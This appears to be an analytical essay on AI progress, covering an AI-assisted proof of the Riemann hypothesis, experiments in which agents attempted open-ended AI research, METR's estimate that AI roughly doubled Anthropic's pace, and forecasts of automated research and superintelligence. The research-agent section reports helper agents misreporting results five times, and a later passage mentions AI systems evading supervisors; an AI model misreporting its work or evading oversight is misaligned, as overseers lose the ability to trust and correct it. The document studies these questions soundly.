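### Mathematics

Mathematics is the most recent case and the closest to general reasoning. In 2023, GPT-4 earned four of the ten points for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Each model scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, which roughly one contestant in ten wins.

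Olympiad problems are much easier than research. Also in July 2025, Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, and the best AI score was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only problem in it that no AI had yet solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). FrontierMath problems have known answers, and Todd had expected a larger gap between answering them and having original insights.

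*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces six months of progress in mathematics, from a somewhat famous problem to the most famous one. OpenAI resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026. The proof for Navier–Stokes followed in September, and hundreds of smaller results followed in October. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how precisely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. Forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035.

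Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
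3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independently written checkers accepted every step.

The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines within five days, and that the rewritten proof also passed every check.

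AI therefore took 16 months to go from gold-medal level to helping to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. That is reasonable as a claim about solving problems, but the proof was a joint effort, and mathematics involves more than finding proofs.

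### What people contributed to the proof

Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. In his own account, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he set the direction by proposing to combine two approaches that worked in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, the argument involves a long chain of a standard operation in number theory, and Claude suggested that the chain's length should be the square root of the range of numbers under study, or about a thousand links for numbers up to a million.

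Other people contributed indirectly. The argument derives from an existing proof of a related result, and one number theorist told *Quanta Magazine* that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathlib contains more than two million lines of code, written by hundreds or perhaps thousands of people over several years.

Gary Marcus's *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude* (2026) argues that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, and that an AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. Some evidence supports the first claim. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, though it had made progress on a related problem. At the time, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week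 earlier. The proof came three months later, so the August failure is weak evidence of what the next model could do unaided.

Less famous problems needed much less guidance. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *Quanta* counts 377 results in that release, and Williams counts 706.

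Nobody can yet properly explain the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, but it still leaves thirteen hypotheses to prove in ordinary mathematical language. Alpöge first said a written version would be 250,000 pages long, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke and that the real figure is 60,000.

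### From single fields to general ability

Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory, an amazing feat that didn't generalise to much else. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who worked on Navier–Stokes, had called OpenAI's September result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison is misleading in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and does some freelance jobs as well as professionals. But Marcus's main reason for caution is sound: Lean can check with certainty whether a proof is right, and hardly any other field has a comparable check.

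Games have the same advantage, but most whole jobs don't. A company that reorganises its sales department may wait two years for the results, and will never find out how a different plan would have worked.

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion from the same premise. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He and Marcus agree that testing matters, but disagree mostly about how much important work is testable. AI research is partly testable. A computer can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, but it can't measure general ability above human level as reliably.

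Yudkowsky also points out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can dismiss it as a famous problem that happened to be easy for AI. The other cases are more open to the charge of selection bias. A list of fields in which machines have passed the human range leaves out every field in which they are still partway through it, and those are likely to include the slowest. Comparisons can be difficult even in the fields researchers do study. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that people often test programs only against experts, so there is no date for when the programs passed beginners, and that on some tasks humans and machines differ more in kind than in degree.

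The starting point matters just as much. Go programs took more than 30 years to reach the top from beginner level, about six years from strong amateur level, and 19 months from AlphaGo's victory over the European champion in October 2015. The first interval is the relevant one for someone who defines AGI by the median adult, and the last is for someone who defines it by top experts.

Superintelligence could come long after AGI even if AI passes through the human range quickly in every field, because it may enter that range at different times in different fields. Suppose AI takes three years in each of ten fields to go from the level of an average professional to far beyond the best, and that it reaches the average level in one new field every two years from 2016 to 2034. Superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the best professionals in all ten fields, would then arrive in 2037. If AGI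 means average ability in six fields, it arrives in 2026 and the gap is 11 years. If it means average ability in all ten, it arrives in 2034 and the gap is three years.

The cases make a long pause at human level unlikely in fields where a computer can check the results. Chess programs' ratings rose by about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and by about 47 a year from then until 2020, so the pace hardly changed after they passed the best human. But a chess program can't design a better chess program, so this record leaves out the feedback loop that could make the step from AGI to superintelligence much faster. Without that loop, mathematics and the last stage of Go suggest a gap of a year or two between expert and clearly superhuman ability in easily tested fields. They provide little support for a gap that short across all cognitive work, which includes fields where it takes people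 a long time to find out whether they were right.

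## AI systems doing AI research: experiments and measured speed-up

Unlike a chess program, a language model can write training code, run experiments and analyse the results, so it can help to build its successor. Researchers have tried two ways of finding out how much this matters. Some give AI agents a research problem and judge the results, and in 2026 the agents mostly failed. Others measure how fast an AI company is improving its models. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

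### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked an agent to write its own paper on the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

They did this with two papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, a separate GPU allowance, and full web access. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

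The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

The research was much worse than the engineering. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours on the basis of small experiments, and spent its remaining days arguing that no approach of this kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

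The agents also had trouble using criticism. Their AI reviewer never accepted a draft and found many of the faults that human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A reliable AI reviewer would be valuable because a company could use its verdicts to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

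Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make the papers more impressive. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

A rerun of the second problem with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced much the same failures, so they probably weren't specific to one model or set of tools. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

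Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The result was not a great surprise to the collaborators, whose median forecast had given the agents only a 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better.

*ResearchGym* (2026) reports similar weaknesses on another set of research tasks, including impatience, poor use of time and overconfidence in weak hypotheses. Yet in one run, an agent beat the solution from a paper that a leading machine learning conference had singled out in 2025. An unreliable agent can be very useful if its successes are easy to recognise. Suppose one run in fifty produces a real improvement and an automatic test can detect it. A company that makes 1,000 runs then gets about 20 improvements, which it could otherwise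 find only by having someone read the papers from all 1,000 runs.

Agents are already strong at tasks that can be tested automatically. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at making a small language model train faster. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how such results led to speculation that recursive self-improvement was close. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended rather than aimed at improving a score that a computer can check. Their result matters a great deal for forecasts if most of the work is open-ended, and much less if most of it is aimed at improving such scores.

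### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best evidence on this comes from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

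The main public estimate rests on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmark results into one score. The method has three steps:

1. Score each of Anthropic's models on the index, including models it never released.
2. Date each model. For an unreleased one, METR could use the day when most employees got access to it.
3. Compare how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

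Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period as in the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR, which also drew on confidential evidence, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with this conclusion.

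METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

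Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

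Anthropic's earlier public statements were more cautious than METR's, although the company had a possible motive to exaggerate. It was about to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and investors like fast progress. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version expressed less certainty about this, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

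According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches a threshold in its safety policy when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and when automated research is a plausible cause of the speed-up. Anthropic said in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already met it.

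### Other explanations for the faster pace

The acceleration may partly reflect Anthropic's starting point. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Before METR's assessment, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and might just have caught up.

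Todd also suggested that Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute. Its Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as earlier ones, so it may have been about five times as large. A company can bring progress forward this way once, but can't keep making such large increases. METR was able to reject faster growth in training compute as the explanation because it had access to internal figures.

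The public data also fit a single jump. Suppose an index normally rises ten points a year, and one exceptional model adds another ten. Progress looks twice as fast that year, then returns to ten points the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's released models could fit this pattern, with the jump at Mythos. He replies that the pattern disappears once METR's data on newer, unreleased models are included. This is a good reply, but it depends on a few models that outsiders cannot test.

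People can also speed up progress without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. But the first of these models came out in 2024, so METR's baseline period already includes some of their effect.

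Finally, METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and it considers the link to broader ability uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, takes these limitations seriously but still finds the central result significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a benchmark, a much better successor can score only slightly higher, so old benchmarks may understate the acceleration.

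There is therefore fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's scores are rising faster, but weaker evidence that AI is a major cause. Much of the evidence for AI's role is secret, and the 80% figure is a judgement that could easily be wrong.

### Asking people how much AI helps them

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects on their own work. In November 2025, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 gave a median estimate of 2 times and a mean of more than 3, according to a post by METR's Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by the forum user wunan. The figure for Mythos in 2026 was 4 times. By October 2026 the average was about 12 times for the best internal model, but this came from informal emoji polls of staff, which METR treated as very loose evidence. These estimates come from different groups answering different questions, so they don't form a reliable trend.

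People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it. The tools have improved so much since then that the trial is no guide to today's speed-up. It is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, because the developers had just done the work and were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

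When METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment, the new data were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, a problem that grows as AI becomes more useful. Those developers are probably the ones AI helps most, so their absence makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long each task took. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in 2025, but it could no longer say by how much.

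METR (2026) made related criticisms of Anthropic's surveys in its review of the company's February risk report. It found that the survey results cited in the report were little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the answers.

Even an accurate answer can mislead, because people do different work once they have AI. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on code and 20 on everything else, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. The old week's work would now take 2 + 20 = 22 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the researcher may keep spending 20 hours on code and produce ten times as much. Without AI, that new week's work would have taken 200 + 20 = 220 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 5.5 times.

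METR (2026) shows that the gain in useful work lies between these two figures, so for this researcher it is from 1.8 to 5.5 times.

The first figure is too low because it leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made faster. The second is too high because many of the new tasks were not worth doing before. For example, the tenth variation on an experiment may have taken a day to set up in 2024, but nobody would have spent a day on it. METR (2026) therefore asked people in a separate survey about the value of their work as well as its speed. Someone who answers "12 times" may be thinking of the new tasks, and for those the answer could be correct.

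Anthropic has also published a graph showing how the share of its research tasks at each level of automation has changed. Lifland and colleagues use it as one of several ways to estimate when full automation will arrive. Epoch AI has attempted something similar for AI research in general, with a list of more than sixty tasks that it rates from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them. Such lists avoid relying on people's sense of how fast they are working, but the results depend heavily on how the work is divided into tasks. For example, an AI that does 55 of 60 tasks may still leave people with the five that take the longest.

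### Why 1.7 times the productivity is not 1.7 times the progress

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. That is a much bigger change than making its staff 1.7 times as productive. Cotra gives two reasons:

1. AI progress comes from bigger training runs as well as from better algorithms, and researchers mainly improve the algorithms.
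2. To find better algorithms, researchers need chips for experiments as well as their own time.

As a simple case, suppose that algorithms normally account for half of progress, and that research output grows with the square root of labour because chips matter as much as people. If AI makes each researcher u times as fast and the supply of chips grows as before, the overall pace becomes

$$g = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{u}$$

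If researchers work 1.7 times as fast (u = 1.7), algorithms improve about 1.3 times as fast, the square root of 1.7, and overall progress is only 1.15 times as fast. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithms have to improve 2.4 times as fast, which requires researchers to work about 5.8 times as fast (2.4²). Doubling the rate of overall progress requires researchers to work nine times as fast, which is the top of Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

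AI also helps more if it makes each researcher faster than if it has the same effect as hiring more people. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research output grows as about the 0.5 power of researchers' speed but only as the 0.3 power of their number. The table applies both exponents to the simple case.

| Uplift in labour | Overall progress if researchers work that much faster | Overall progress if there are that many more of them |
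|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.15 times | 1.09 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.26 times |
| 5.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.35 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times | 1.55 times |
| 39 times | 3.6 times | 2 times |

This may explain part of a dispute between Anthropic and its critics. When staff reported an uplift of about 4 times from Mythos, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times as much, or about 40 times. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the required uplift at about 5 times and says the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8. Redwood Research's figure is for researchers who do everything faster, while Anthropic's is close to the table's answer for extra staff, so the two sides may partly have meant different things by "uplift".

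The emoji polls also look less absurd after this conversion, because an uplift of 12 would make overall progress 1.55 to 2.2 times as fast, which is compatible with METR's estimate. But the assumptions in the simple case are rough, and several other combinations of numbers would fit too.

Cotra adds that a company making discoveries twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, while its human workforce grows only as quickly as before. AI therefore has to contribute more and more to keep progress at the doubled pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the uplift at Anthropic might need to be about 10 times, equivalent to giving researchers ten days for every calendar day.

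### How agents can fail alone and still speed up research

The experiments and METR's estimate measure different things. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could complete a project without people. At Anthropic, people still choose the questions and decide when to give up on an idea. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs that this might change soon.

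Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, 80 for engineering and 20 for judgement. An agent with poor judgement that works alone produces a bad paper, as both agents did in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. But if the researcher spends 20 hours on judgement and five supervising the agent's engineering, the project takes the researcher 25 hours. An agent that fails when working alone could therefore still make a researcher four times as productive.

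Even if AI did all the engineering instantly, the researcher would be at most five times as fast, because 20 hours of judgement would remain. A tenfold speed-up would require judgement to take up no more than a tenth of the original time, or AI to speed up judgement too. If both Cotra's estimate and the experiments are right, either most AI research is engineering or the models inside Anthropic have better judgement than the ones outsiders tested.

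The second possibility is realistic. Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models by the autumn, while Kirgis and colleagues mainly tested Opus 4.8. They could not test Fable 5, whose advanced AI research abilities Anthropic had deliberately limited.

### Signs that acceleration is feeding on itself

A faster pace doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion has begun. If Anthropic's progress went from 1 unit a year to 2 and stayed there, superintelligence would arrive sooner, but the pace would have stopped rising. A pace that kept rising, say from 1 to 2 to 3.5 to 7 units a year, would be stronger evidence of an explosion if the supply of chips grew no faster than before.

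Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In the growth models, the condition that r exceed 1 refers to the strength of the whole loop. Davidson thinks METR's findings are good evidence that the first stage is stronger than expected, because a moderate improvement in models seems to have added a lot of labour.

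The evidence on the second stage is more limited. Progress has roughly doubled without running into a shortage of chips for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views about such shortages. A shortage could still slow progress later, when there is more AI labour for each chip. On the third stage, some recent progress seems to have come from AI becoming easier to improve, for instance through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is likely to come much sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

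The clearest sign of an intelligence explosion would be AI progress that got faster every six months while chip spending and hiring stayed on their old trends. The acceleration would have to appear in unreleased models and on new, harder benchmarks, because models already score near the maximum on the old ones. If AI were causing the acceleration, each improvement in models should also be followed by a measurable increase in what research teams discover.

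A company could test that directly by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a month before the others and comparing how much computing each group's discoveries save. Staff might accept a one-month wait, unlike the developers who refused to work without AI at all. Such a test would be better than a poll because it would measure discoveries instead of impressions.

Companies could also publish figures that need no experiment. If AI is replacing research labour, the share of research spending that goes to computing instead of wages should rise, and researchers should spend less time on work that AI can do. Regular comparisons between AI working alone and AI working with people would show when human judgement stops improving the results. Records of how often AI systems evade their supervisors would show whether oversight is keeping up, which measures of research speed can't show.

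If Anthropic held steady at the doubled pace with normal hiring, AI would have to be contributing more every year, because discoveries get harder. The feedback loop would then be strong enough to offset the growing difficulty, but not to increase the pace further. If the pace instead fell back to its old level while staff were using much better models, 2026 was most likely a single jump.

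## Forecasts that date each milestone separately

METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic changed some forecasts within days. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave even odds that AI could replace an AI company's human researchers before 2029. In November, Lifland, Kokotajlo and four colleagues all thought AI would probably reach this point in 2027.

The group rarely forecasts "AGI". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly replaces the word with a sequence of milestones.

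| Milestone | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

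Each milestone also has a more exact definition. A TED-AI is an AI that could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in today's United States, given three months and the resources of a large technology company. It doesn't need robots, and because there may not be enough chips to do all the jobs at once, it doesn't have to do that either.

For superintelligence, the group measures leads in standard deviations, which are based on how much people differ. If the best person is four standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence must be twelve above it. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 10^32 would be that able, so nobody could check whether an AI had reached the threshold by comparing it with people.

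When the group does use "AGI", it means TED-AI. By that definition, AI has already taken over AI research when AGI arrives, so most of the acceleration happens before the gap between AGI and superintelligence begins.

### The three stages of the December 2025 model

The model first estimates when AI will automate coding by extending the trend in METR's time horizon for software tasks until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. The trend may slow if chips, money or staff grow more slowly, and accelerate if AI speeds up research. It should also steepen eventually, because an AI that beats people at coding tasks of any length has an infinite horizon.

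Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The forecast date also depends heavily on the shape of the trend. With his other settings unchanged, a steepening trend gave an Automated Coder in 2029 and a plain exponential one gave 2034.

The next stage runs from the Automated Coder to the SAR and depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AI with good taste learns more from each experiment, which matters when coding takes little effort and chips are scarce. The stage is short if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, or if its taste improves quickly. The group estimated the rate of improvement from how fast AI had moved through the range of human performance on various measures.

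In the last stage, AI improves AI without human researchers. If only the AI's taste improves, with no extra chips, each doubling of its research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last in the model's median case. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster.

In the model behind *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take under ten months at that rate, but six and a half years if each takes 20% longer than the last. The newer model partly offsets this slowdown by letting the company keep buying chips. Its simulations range from superintelligence within months of a SAR to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more computing power arrives.

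With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In February 2026, Lifland's median for the same interval was about two years and Kokotajlo's was about one year.

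### How the dates moved

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The table compares the scenario with the group's main forecasts since then. Dates are medians unless the table gives a probability. K stands for Kokotajlo, L for Lifland and H for their co-author Brendan Halstead. A dash marks a milestone that wasn't among the main forecasts.

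| Forecast | Automated coding | SAR | TED-AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, scenario | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | By the end of 2027 |
| April 2025, medians | K 2028, L 2030 | – | K 2028, L 2031 | – |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | K late 2029, L mid-2032 | – | K December 2030, L January 2035 | After automated coding: K about 1 year, L about 2 |
| April 2026 | K mid-2028, L mid-2030 | – | K about mid-2029, L about mid-2033 | – |
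| August 2026 | K November 2027, H January 2029, L January 2030 | K end of 2028 | – | – |
| November 2026 | – | Probably in 2027 (all six) | 35–65% before 2028 | – |

Subtracting one median date from another doesn't give the median interval between them. In the third row, Lifland's dates for automated coding and TED-AI are two and a half years apart, but the median time from automated coding all the way to superintelligence was only about two years. A minority of very slow takeoffs can push the TED-AI date back without changing the median interval much.

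The coding column also understates the delay between April and December 2025. The April forecasts were for a "superhuman coder", equivalent to giving a company 30 copies of each of its programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The December forecasts were for an Automated Coder, which is easier to build, so its date should have been earlier.

With Lifland's median settings, the model's date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributes about two of those five years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. The old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. It also had a bug that overstated how much early AI systems helped. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and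 revised estimates, mostly about time horizons, each added about a year.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates back towards the present in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, citing faster growth in time horizons and the popularity of coding agents. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change was based on his judgement of one model, not on a new measurement of the trend. It removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months.

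By August, the group had added two other ways to date an Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred the second. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The number of doublings needed is

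$$\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 4.2,$$

which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. The full model, in which the doublings get faster as AI takes over more of the work, gave an earlier date.

The answer is sensitive to how much AI sped programmers up in August, which is hard to measure. If the speedup was only 4%, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

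All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for confidence. But he chose the settings for each of them, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that existing views may have influenced such choices. The medians also don't show how much the forecasters' uncertainty differed. Kokotajlo put 80% of his probability for an Automated Coder between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

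### Did the group "delay" AGI?

When the dates moved later in December 2025, several newspapers reported a retreat. *The Guardian*'s headline said that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* answered that coverage and listed three errors:

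1. Some articles implied that the group had been confident of a milestone such as AGI in 2027.
2. Some compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one.
3. Some took the date on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, when it used Lifland's settings.

The most likely year (the mode) can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the rest over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total passes 50%. A journalist who mistook these for successive forecasts would report a three-year delay, even though the forecaster hadn't changed their mind.

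Comparing each forecaster's old and new medians for AGI, defined as TED-AI, still shows a delay. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, about three and a half. Comparing the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's new median would wrongly suggest a delay of about eight years.

The group had explained this in 2025, though not prominently. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, said that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed. But in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timing was what the group thought most likely, and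 left open whether that meant the median or the mode. In the January clarification, the group conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very clearly.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already brought their forecasts forward by decades before any newspaper reported a delay of a few years, which makes the delay look less dramatic. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 from late 2022. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

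### The scenario's record

The group's first grade for *AI 2027*, about 65% of the predicted pace, had risen to 70–90% by August 2026.

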